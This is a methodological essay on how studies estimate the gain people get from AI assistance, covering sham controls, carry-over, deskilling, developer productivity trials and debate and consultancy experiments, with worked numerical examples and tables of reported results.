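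The most recent of these experiments is reported in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026). Twenty-eight students used an ordinary computer mouse to click back and forth between two targets of varying size and distance, 675 times each. In one of three conditions, they knew the mouse was ordinary. In another, they believed an AI was predicting and correcting their movements. In the third, they believed the AI was also using their heart rate and other signals from a sensor under their left hand. The researchers staged a small connection error to make the deception more convincing, and no participant suspected it.

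| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |

The experiment strongly affected what participants expected, and this was the only statistically significant effect. It had no clear effect on how they used the mouse or on their questionnaire ratings of workload and usability, though in interviews many described the "AI" mouse as smoother or faster.

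Participants missed slightly fewer targets with the supposed AI, whereas they should have missed more if people take less care when they think software will correct them. The study's power calculation assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a person's results in different conditions. If that holds for missed clicks, the 95% interval for the predictive AI runs from about 2.1 points fewer misses to 0.5 points more, which suggests that carelessness had little effect on this task.

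The clicking study is weak evidence about careful judgment, though. A click takes about a second, and participants can see at once whether they have missed, so they have little opportunity or reason to save effort. An overseer checking an argument can stop reading halfway through without any sign that she has missed something. She also makes choices that have no equivalent in a clicking task, such as whether to redo a calculation or look up a source. And the study couldn't produce undercalling, because it had no second attempt.

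### Expecting advice

Psychologists have long studied advice with a task that works like a sequential design. A person estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. Participants usually know from the start that advice will follow, so most of these experiments can't show whether knowing this matters.

Rebholz and Hütter varied the expectation of advice in five experiments with 2,019 people, which they published in 2022 as *The Advice Less Taken*. Their main question was how much weight people give to advice, which researchers calculate as

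$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means a person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. People gave more weight to advice they expected in the two experiments where they completed all the steps for one question before starting the next. Rebholz and Hütter found no evidence of an effect of expecting advice in the three experiments that grouped the steps into blocks.

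This result is about how people revise their answers, not about undercalling, but a change in revision also affects the measured gain. Suppose the right answer is 100, a person first estimates 60, and the advice is 90. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.3, her final estimate is 69, which reduces her error by 9. If she expected the advice and gives it a weight of 0.4, her final estimate is 72, which reduces her error by 12. The gain is a third larger, although her first estimate is the same.

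That difference isn't necessarily a bias. Overseers who use an AI critic every day will expect its comments, so a study in which the comments come as a surprise could underestimate how much they help. To learn whether people who expect help also give worse first answers, researchers need to compare those answers separately from the weight people give to advice. Otherwise they could find a larger gain among people who expect help and wrongly conclude that these people had skimmed.

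### Having to answer first

Having to answer before seeing the AI's output, as in a sequential design, can also affect the assisted score.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested whether having people record a provisional answer before seeing an AI's findings changes how much they rely on the AI. Of 19 veterinary radiologists, some saw the AI's findings on an X-ray from the start, and others had to answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rated it as less useful. They didn't spend measurably more time on the task.

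If committing to a first answer makes people switch to the AI's answer less often, the gain from assistance could be larger or smaller, depending on who is right when they disagree. Suppose an overseer and an AI disagree on 30 answers out of 100, and the AI is right on 20 of them. If the overseer switches to the AI's answer 60% of the time, regardless of who is right, she corrects 12 mistakes and makes 6 new ones, a gain of 6 points. If committing to a first answer makes her switch only 40% of the time, she corrects 8 mistakes and makes 4 new ones, a gain of 4 points. If the AI were right on only 10 of the 30, switching less often would help her.

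People may also become more selective about when to switch. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. For others, the researchers added a step meant to make them think for themselves, such as deciding before they saw the suggestion, waiting for it, or asking for it. People given such a step followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but they rated the most effective designs lowest. The reduction in reliance doesn't show how much of the change came from extra effort.

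Both experiments support FDA's recommendation of a crossover design when people will see the AI's output from the start.

### Pushing participants towards a hypothesis

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth proposed a way to estimate how much participants' wish to please the researchers could affect a study's results. Some participants read that the researchers expect them to do more of whatever the experiment measures, and others read that the researchers expect them to do less. If these messages are at least as strong as the hints in the ordinary study, the two groups' results should mark the limits of those hints' possible effect.

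Here is how the method could work in a study with separate assisted and unaided sessions, using invented numbers:

| Message to the overseers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| "We expect people in this session to do worse than others" | 67% | 81% |
| No message | 70% | 82% |
| "We expect people in this session to do better than others" | 72% | 83% |

The gain measured in the ordinary study is 82 − 70 = 12 points. Participants who think the researchers want the critic to look good might do their best with it and hold back without it, which would give a gain of at most 83 − 67 = 16 points. Participants who think the researchers want the critic to look bad might do the opposite, which would give a gain of at least 81 − 72 = 9 points. Whatever participants in the ordinary study guessed the researchers wanted, the gain without any attempt to please them should be between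 9 and 16 points.

The method assumes that participants' behavior shifts in the direction the researchers push it. An overseer who reads that she will probably do badly alone may instead try harder to prove the researchers wrong. This reaction, compensatory rivalry, is one that the study needs to measure, and it would make the bounds too narrow or even reverse them.

De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks from experimental economics. When the researchers only told participants how they expected them to act, the average difference between the two directions was 0.13 standard deviations. When they told participants that acting that way would do them a favour, the difference was about 0.6. If individual overseers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, these differences would be about 1.3 and 6 points. One task was pressing keys repeatedly, so the experiments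 tested effort as well as choices such as how much money to share.

But it is easier to press more keys on request than to judge more accurately. Because an overseer can always do worse on purpose but can improve only if she wasn't already doing her best, the range for accuracy may extend further down than up.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Mummolo and Peterson repeated several survey experiments and told some participants what the researchers expected to find. According to Tabach's summary in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), this didn't change the size of the treatment effects among more than 12,000 participants. Even paying people to give the expected answers didn't consistently change the results. The outcomes were survey answers, so the experiments showed that people's stated views and choices are hard to change in this way, but didn't test how carefully people work.

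Tabach's own experiment tested whether people work differently when told their work will be scrutinised. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces with a chatbot, and twelve of them read a warning that an AI-text detector would analyse the result. Both groups mostly pasted in the chatbot's text, and their writing didn't differ on any feature that Tabach measured. Judges who compared pairs of texts still picked the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time. The statistical test treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent, but they all involve the same 41 texts, so a few unusual texts could have produced the 54% result. The experiment also had too few writers to be good evidence that the warning didn't affect effort.

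Together, these results suggest that knowing the hypothesis has a small effect on most participants unless the researchers explicitly ask for a particular result. This is only partly reassuring for studies of AI assistance, because undercalling and compensatory rivalry can occur even when participants don't want to please the researchers.

### Why it is hard to fake an argument

A sham alert is possible in colonoscopy because a real alert only marks a place for the doctor to look at and judge for herself. For an AI that only highlights suspicious sentences, researchers could make a similar sham by highlighting sentences at random.

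They can't do this as easily when the AI gives reasons. Take the overseer from the earlier worked example, whose accuracy rises from 70% to 82% with a real critic. Researchers would have to write sham comments for her to read, and each option has a problem:

- **Comments that are plausible but wrong.** These may mislead her. If her accuracy with them is 64%, the comparison with the real critic gives a gain of 18 points, but 6 of those points are damage from the sham.
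- **Vague comments, such as advice to reread the second paragraph.** These may help her. If they raise her accuracy to 74%, the comparison gives a gain of 8 points instead of 12.
- **Comments that are obviously irrelevant.** She will soon realize that they are useless, and she will no longer have the same expectations as someone with the real critic.

An overseer with a real critic also learns over time that the critic's comments are worth reading. Even if the two groups start with the same beliefs, those beliefs will diverge because the comments differ in quality. Researchers can check for this by asking people partway through which version they think they have, as Bulte and colleagues asked their farmers.

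Sham assistance is even harder to create when the assistant has to converse. If an overseer asks the critic why a step is wrong, the critic has to answer, and a good answer gives the overseer real help. In a debate, the arguments are the assistance, so there is no debate left if their content is removed. Consultancy doesn't solve the problem, because a consultant that argues for the wrong answer can persuade the judge of it.

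Researchers can still conceal which of two real critics an overseer has. If she doesn't know whether the comments she sees come from the stronger or the weaker critic, she starts with the same expectations either way, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups is a fair estimate of how much more the stronger critic helps. But this comparison doesn't measure the gain over unaided judgment. That requires a third group that judges without comments, and its members will see that they have none.

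## Unaided performance after people have worked with AI

In a crossover study, half of the unaided judgments come after assisted work. In the second session of the ten-answer example, the overseer may judge answers 6 to 10 alone only minutes after judging answers 1 to 5 with the critic. Perhaps she has stopped rereading difficult passages because the critic usually catches the problem. If so, her unaided score would fall, which would raise the measured gain. Statisticians call the influence of one condition on performance in the next a carry-over effect.

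A four-week washout gives a participant time to forget the answers, but it can't undo a habit she picked up earlier in the same session. If she uses AI every day at work, she also keeps practising the habit throughout the washout. Carry-over can also raise her unaided score if the critic's comments have taught her to recognise errors.

### Giving up after ten minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 online participants. One group worked on problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost access to it and worked on three more alone. The control group worked on the same problems without AI throughout. The AI already had each solution, so a participant could get it by typing "answer?". Anyone could skip a problem by clicking a button.

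The table shows how both groups did on the last three problems, which everyone faced without AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

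The gaps in solve rates were 0.42, 0.19 and 0.42 standard deviations, all statistically significant. The gaps in skip rates were 0.25, 0.10 and 0.42, but the gap in experiment 2 wasn't significant.

Participants got a flat $2.60 or $3.40, and the instructions stated that their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Skipping a problem therefore didn't reduce their pay, and the skip rate measures willingness to try more directly than accuracy does, because a wrong answer can come from lack of skill as well as lack of effort. In experiment 1, the people who had used AI skipped 9 percentage points more of the problems than the control group, but they also answered 7 percentage points more of them incorrectly, so giving up explains only part of the gap in correct answers.

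The 16-point gap in experiment 1 is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In experiment 2, the researchers instead screened participants with a pretest done without AI. They excluded similar shares of both groups and found a gap of 6 points.

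Some of that gap may come from practice. People in the control group had worked through 11 problems themselves, and one of the three test problems was an exact repeat of one of those. In a crossover, missing practice would leave the overseer's unaided score unchanged, but losing persistence would lower it. The AI group in experiment 2 scored 3 to 4 points lower on the test than on the pretest, while the control group scored 1 point higher. But the test was harder than the pretest, so the AI group may not have got worse at fractions.

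In experiment 2, the 61% of people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for those who didn't use it. People chose how to use the AI, so the gaps in scores may reflect existing differences between the groups. If using the AI did cause the gaps, a critic that gives verdicts would produce more carry-over than one that only shows evidence.

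One objection is that people rarely lose a tool so abruptly. The instructions warned that ChatGPT would be missing for some problems, but participants didn't know which, and some may have skipped problems out of annoyance. In experiments 2 and 3, Liu and colleagues gave the control group a sidebar too and removed it before the test. Both groups therefore saw a similar change on screen, but the control group lost only a few worked examples or reading tips, while the ChatGPT group lost a source of answers.

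The objection is weaker for a crossover that mixes both conditions in one session, because overseers in that design also switch suddenly from assisted to unaided work. It is stronger when the unaided session is on another day and people know in advance that they will work alone. Paying for correct answers might also reduce the effect, but none of the three experiments tested this.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI arrived

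Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a similar change over months of clinical work. They compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced detection software.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopy patients (28.4%) before AI software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5). A researcher who compared AI-assisted colonoscopies with unaided ones from the same months would therefore measure a gain 6 points larger than if they had used the earlier baseline.

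The doctors may have come to rely on the software, but nobody assigned the two periods at random, so other changes could explain the fall. The review mentions the season, trends over time and differences between patients. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed to workload, because the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had not come to rely on the software.

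Chance may also have contributed to the fall in detection. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But if a centre's rate was high partly by luck, it will also tend to be lower in the next three months.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before they used the software and in 30.0% after they stopped using it. The confidence interval still includes a fall of about 4 percentage points.

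The Polish study measured doctors' unaided work while they were still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone. If so, a crossover study that alternates between conditions would have more carry-over than one with long separate blocks.

People's unaided accuracy after using AI can be the right baseline, even if it is lower than before. For example, a hospital deciding whether to switch the software off needs to know how its doctors will perform after having used it.

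### Detecting carry-over by comparing the two orders

In a hypothetical crossover, overseers work under one condition per session, and a coin flip decides which comes first. As in the earlier worked example, they are right 70% of the time alone and 82% with the critic, a true gain of 12 points. Practice adds 2 points to everyone's score in the second session, and working with the critic first lowers a later unaided score by 6 points.

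| Order | First session | Second session | Gain | Sum of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, then critic | 70% | 84% | 14 points | 154 |
| Critic, then alone | 82% | 66% | 16 points | 148 |

The average gain is 15 points, which is 3 points too high. Practice doesn't explain the excess, because it raises the gain in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other.

Without carry-over, both sums would be 154. They differ by 6 points, which is the size of the carry-over, and half of that, 3 points, is the bias in the measured gain. Comparing only the unaided scores, 70% and 66%, would suggest a carry-over of 4 points, because practice offsets the other 2.

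Researchers could subtract the 3 points of bias from the measured gain of 15, but this amounts to discarding the second session. Call the scores of the group that starts alone $a_1$ and $a_2$, and those of the group that starts with the critic $b_1$ and $b_2$. Then

$$\frac{(a_2-a_1)+(b_1-b_2)}{2}-\frac{(a_1+a_2)-(b_1+b_2)}{2}=b_1-a_1$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the groups in the first session, 82 − 70 = 12. Nobody has switched conditions yet, so there is no carry-over. But the comparison is now between different people, which adds noise.

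Suppose there are 20 overseers in each order, their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.7. The standard error is 1.2 points for the full crossover and 3.2 for the first session alone. The crossover's 95% interval is about 12.5 to 17.5, which excludes the true gain of 12. The first session's interval is about 6 to 18, which includes it. Researchers would need nearly seven times as many overseers to match the crossover's precision using only first-session data.

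The comparison of sums is even noisier, with a standard error of 5.8 points. With 40 overseers, it would usually miss a carry-over of 6 points, and an 80% chance of detecting one would require about 300 overseers. Finding no significant carry-over in a small crossover study is therefore very weak evidence that there was none.

Adding a third group that works alone in both sessions would help more. In this example, that group would score 72% in the second session, and the 6-point difference between its score and that of the overseers who had just used the critic would measure the carry-over directly. With 20 people in each group, that difference has a standard error of 3.2 points.

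### Programmers who don't want to work without AI

Studying people before they have used AI is becoming harder, and some heavy users no longer agree to work without it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers.

In the original experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The developers listed their tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

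If developers had held back on the tasks without AI, AI would have looked faster, so holding back can't explain this result. Extra effort on those tasks could explain it, but the experiment didn't measure effort. Becker and colleagues also point out that developers' skills may fade as they use AI more, so a speed-up among heavy users might come partly from their having become slower without it.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and now paid $50 an hour. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, for several reasons:

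- More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because they might have to spend 20 hours on them alone.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of these tasks.

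METR thinks the lower pay probably contributed, but that the main cause was that developers now expected more from AI.

Reluctance to work without AI can bias a study in either direction. If an overseer takes part but skims her unaided cases, the measured gain from AI will be too large. If she stays away, or withholds the cases on which she most wants help, it will be too small. Paying her more might bring her back into the study, but she could still skim her unaided cases.

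Holding back tasks can change the measured gain even if everyone works as hard as usual. Suppose a critic adds 6 points of accuracy on 60 routine answers and 30 points on 40 long proofs, for an average gain of 15.6 points. If overseers hold back half of the proofs, the average gain on the remaining 80 answers falls to 12 points. Random assignment still makes this a fair estimate for those 80. Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem, because people drop them after learning which condition they are in. If they abandon the hardest unaided tasks, the two conditions are no longer comparable.

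Oversight researchers can avoid some of this by choosing the cases themselves, but overseers can still refuse to take part, quit or skip cases, so the results depend on how researchers count skipped cases. In the first fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, the share of test problems solved was 16 percentage points lower among people who had used AI than in the control group. Among the problems people attempted, the gap was about 11 points (71% against 82%). A researcher who treated skipped problems as missing data would leave some of the lost effort out of the results.

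METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay and giving developers fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, so that nobody would have a reason to hold back particular tasks. But with that design, even more people might refuse to take part, and the comparison would be less precise.

Surveys avoid the problem because nobody has to work without AI. In one survey, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But the developers in the original experiment believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup.

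### What people who run these trials report

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of studies that measure how access to AI changes human performance. Most of the studies were randomized trials, and half of them had 110 participants or fewer. The interviews are evidence of the problems researchers struggle with, but they don't measure how large the resulting biases are. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

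Several interviewees doubted that there is a natural condition "without AI". People in a control group always have some technology, and AI is now part of much of it. METR, for example, let developers use search engines on the tasks they had to do without AI, although these engines sometimes use AI. Two studies of the same critic can therefore report different gains if only one allowed a search engine in the unaided condition.

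The baseline also shifts over time. One interviewee said that the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with AI. If overseers' unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 66% over a year while their accuracy with the critic stays at 82%, the measured gain grows from 12 to 16 points even though the critic has not improved.

Comparing each new system only with the one before it creates what the same interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. If five successive critics each added 2 points, each would look like a minor improvement, but together they would raise accuracy by 10 points. To detect the total change, researchers need a fixed reference point, such as the accuracy of people working without a critic at the start.

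Researchers also need to know how much AI their participants normally use. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had only two students write without AI in their pilot study of student essays, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*. One of the two, a habitual AI user, found it very hard. The team suggests grouping participants by their usual AI use in future studies, which would show whether habitual users do worse without it.

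Interviewees also worried about cheating, because people in a control group can easily open a chatbot. Their remedies included restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Paskov and colleagues note that rewarding good performance gives the control group more reason to cheat. A bonus for correct unaided answers, meant to stop overseers from skimming, may therefore lead them to consult an AI in secret, which would raise their unaided scores and make the measured gain too small. Even in METR's original experiment, which paid by the hour, Becker and colleagues found forbidden AI use in 3 of the 54 screen recordings they checked.

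## How debate and oversight experiments measured unaided judgment

Oversight researchers usually get an unaided score by asking each judge for an answer before the help arrives, or by having other people do the whole task without help. None of the experiments described here varied whether people knew that their unaided answers would serve as a baseline. But the instructions, pay and time limits give some idea of how much reason people had to hold back on those answers, and the task limits how much accuracy they could have lost by doing so.

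### The first baselines

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues compared people who read arguments for two competing answers with people who read none. The arguments didn't help, and neither did a second round of counter-arguments in a follow-up study.

Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people question a chatbot about difficult multiple-choice questions. People with the chatbot did better than both baselines, people alone and the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and copied the chatbot when they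 didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the chatbot doesn't, so the gain should shrink as models improve.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used consultancy as the baseline for debate, so judges had help in both conditions. The debaters and consultants could read a story that the judges couldn't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) also hid the story from judges, but had some people answer from the question alone. These people were right 60% of the time, compared with 88% for people who judged a debate.

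Hiding the story from judges largely keeps changes in effort from affecting the baseline, because a judge who can't read the story can do little more than guess. But most overseers can check at least some of what an AI tells them, and the benefit of debate is less clear when nothing is hidden. In later work by Kenton and colleagues (2024), which used AI models as judges, debate then no longer consistently beat answering the question directly, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues.

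### Asking the same judge before and after

Three newer experiments used a sequential design. Carro and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on questions about little-known technologies. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested the same two methods on claims about COVID-19. In the first of their two studies, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer questions before and after talking to a chatbot. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

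| | Carro and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | Debate: 41.3%, 57.6%. Consultancy: 51.3%, 48.8% | Debate: 63.2%, 70.1%. Consultancy: 61.4%, 60.0% | 55%, 71% |
| What judges knew at the first answer | The purpose of the study, and that they must not use outside sources | Most had done the task before, so they knew that AI arguments would follow | How to question the chatbot, from a tutorial |
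| Pay | By the hour, with some bonuses | About $16 an hour for the screening survey; no rate given for judging | £18.16, plus a possible £6 for good questioning |
| Time | Not given for the first answer | About 11 minutes for the whole task | About 7 minutes a question, including the chat |
| Checks on effort | An attention check after the debate; exclusion of very fast participants | Exclusion of abnormally short sessions | Exclusion of people who averaged under 2 minutes a question |

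None of the payments in the table rewarded a correct first answer. Carro and colleagues mention bonuses in some cases but don't say that any depended on accuracy.

The checks on effort wouldn't catch a careless first answer either. Carro and colleagues asked their attention question after the debate, about the subject of the debate, so someone who clicked through the first answer and then read the debate would pass. Limits on total time would also miss a careless first answer, because rushing it changes the total by only a few seconds.

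Carro and colleagues argue that asking judges for answers before and after they receive help controls for what they already know. Suppose 65 of 100 judges are right after a debate, and 65 of another 100 are right after a consultancy. If 50 of the debate judges and 60 of the consultancy judges were right at the start, debate added 15 points and consultancy added 5, a difference that final scores alone would not show. Asking each judge first also avoids the need for a separate unaided group, which might happen to know more or less than the judges who get help.

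This works only if the first answer reflects what the judge knows, which it won't if she undercalls.

### How balancing beliefs protects the average

Before asking a specific question, Carro and colleagues asked each judge which of two general statements she believed. In one example, the statements were that humans have developed supersonic aircraft and that they haven't. The specific question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded unsuccessful research. A judge who believes that such aircraft don't exist should choose the second answer, which is false.

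The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs. When one group was too large, a script randomly removed some of its judges. This made the groups easier to compare and let the researchers see whether a debate corrects mistaken judges and whether it misleads judges who start out right.

| Group | General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
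| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Balancing also meant that trying harder would hardly have changed the average first score, unless judges knew something about the subject beyond their general beliefs. If every debate judge had reasoned perfectly from her general belief, the 47 with a true belief would have been right and the other 45 wrong, for an accuracy of 51%. Random clicking would have given about 50%.

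The debate group started at 41.3%, which is lower than both figures, so random clicking can't explain it. The low score comes from the judges with false beliefs, who were right only 20% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% in the other four groups. If those 45 judges had guessed at random, they would probably have scored higher, and the measured gain from debate would have been smaller.

Judges in the consultancy group also answered twice, with time to think in between. If careless first answers had produced the gain from debate, some of the same improvement should have appeared after consultancy. In the debate group, 19 judges changed from a wrong answer to a right one and 4 changed from right to wrong. In the consultancy group, 16 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Average confidence in first answers was also nearly the same, at 58 out of 100 before debate and 57 before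 consultancy, which suggests that neither group was noticeably less willing to commit to an answer than the other.

Consultancy can weaken this check by lowering judges' accuracy, which hides any gain from the second look. In the COVID-19 experiment, when judges started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong one, only 49% were still right at the end. Carro and colleagues also paid their debate judges more, an average of £16.93 an hour against £11.48 for consultancy, so the two groups may have differed in effort because of pay.

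### Where the order of the methods matters

Rahman and colleagues selected 68 judges from 650 people who completed a survey. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges first rated a claim as true or false and gave their confidence. They then had three rounds of exchanges with one or two AIs and judged the claim again.

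All 68 judges did consultancy first, so the debate judges had more practice. The researchers chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

Rahman and colleagues report final accuracies of 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy, a 10-point advantage for debate. First answers were only 1.8 points more accurate in the debate sessions, so the selected judges didn't know much more about the claims. Subtracting this difference leaves an advantage of about 8 points, but it can't correct for differences in how carefully people read arguments. Judges chosen for their thoughtful engagement might also have gained more from consultancy if they had done it again.

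Undercalling is also more plausible here than in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which each person judged only one claim. The COVID-19 judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancy tasks or 8.8 debate tasks. After the first, they knew that their initial click had no consequences and that they would have to write a comment in each of three rounds. Their first answers were right a little over 60% of the time, so they knew something about the subject and might have scored higher with more thought. But they couldn't look anything up, which limited how much more accurate they could have been.

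### A bonus for questioning, not for guessing

Recchia and colleagues tested incentives by telling half of their participants about a possible £6 bonus. Knowing about the bonus had no detectable effect on the accuracy of participants' answers or on the probabilities they gave.

This might seem to show that effort matters little for the unaided score, but the bonus didn't depend on that score. It rewarded people for questioning the chatbot well, which the researchers measured as follows:

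1. They gave a participant's conversation to the chatbot and told it to imitate her way of asking questions.
2. The chatbot then answered 72 similar questions, of which it normally got 75% right.
3. The participant earned £6 if the chatbot's accuracy rose by at least 10 percentage points.

Nobody earned the bonus, although one participant's conversations brought the chatbot to 84.9%, just short of the target.

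Participants made their first guess before the conversation began, and a better guess wouldn't have helped them win the £6. Anyone who wanted the money had a reason to guess quickly and save their energy for the chat. The experiment therefore tests whether paying for good questions leads to better answers. To test effort on the unaided answer, the researchers would have had to pay for that answer.

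The results suggest that a careless first guess would hardly have affected the final answer. The chatbot's own answers were right 75% of the time, and people who had talked to it were right 71% of the time, so anyone who always adopted its answer would have beaten the average participant without making a first guess. If people did guess carelessly, nearly all of the accuracy they lost on the first guess would have been added to the measured gain.

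It is unclear how much accuracy participants could have lost by not trying. They scored 55% on questions with two possible answers, which is close to chance, so they may have known almost nothing or they may not have tried. Ignorance is the more likely explanation, because the researchers chose questions that should be hard for anyone without special training, and participants were right only 60% of the time even when they said they were doing more than guessing.

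### What people can do without the AI

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues used questions from the same four fields but gave people a search engine. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, the freelancers estimated the probability of each answer, read an answer from GPT-4 that they knew was usually but not always right, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. All of the freelancers recorded their screens during the research, which shows their effort much better than a total time would.

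A separate group of ten people did the task with web searches and no AI help.

| Group | People | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer and web search | Control group | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, list of things to look up, and web search | Intervention group | 73% |

The AI seems to have added almost nothing. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for their average is about 64% to 82%. They also weren't randomly assigned. Two of them outscored all 106 freelancers, and two others did worse than nearly everyone.

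A before-and-after baseline from the same study gives a very different impression. In the control group, the average log-odds of the right answer rose from 0.14 to 1.31, equivalent to a rise in probability from about 53% to 79%. Only about a third of the rise in log-odds came when people read GPT-4's answer, and the rest came during their online research. If the researchers hadn't recorded an estimate between the first and last, the AI might have seemed responsible for the whole rise.

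People working alone were close to chance when they had to guess, and right 73% of the time when they could spend 20 minutes searching. Even a large change in how hard people tried on a first guess would probably matter less than whether they had time to search. A before-and-after design is misleading if people get something besides the AI, such as time or a search engine, between the two answers.

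Effort should also matter more when people can search. A person with a browser can always open another page, so she can skip more work than a judge who has only her memory and will run out of things to try within a minute.

### Separate raters who could search the web

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind obtained their unaided scores from separate groups of online workers, who could do research on the web. In the first round, 475 people checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot. Each sentence got an average of 5.5 ratings, and 75.1% of individual ratings were correct.

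Reactions to the comparison are unlikely to have affected this baseline. Nobody had AI help in that round, so participants had no assisted group to envy or try to beat. The tutorial explained why checking AI output matters and asked people to put quality before quantity. In later rounds, only the assisted groups read the part of the tutorial that described the assistant. Each person gave only one answer per sentence, so nobody could save effort for a second attempt.

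The researchers paid participants by the hour, which gives people little reason to hurry but doesn't reward them for being right. Participants took longer per sentence with every form of assistance than without it, so some of the benefit of assistance could come from the extra time.

In the second round, only search results with quoted evidence significantly raised accuracy on the 280 hardest sentences, probably by 6 points. Jain and colleagues give unaided accuracy as 69.3% in a chart caption, which would make the gain 4 points, but as 67.3% in their statistical appendix. The lower figure matches the separate results they report for sentences the AI judged correctly and those it judged incorrectly.

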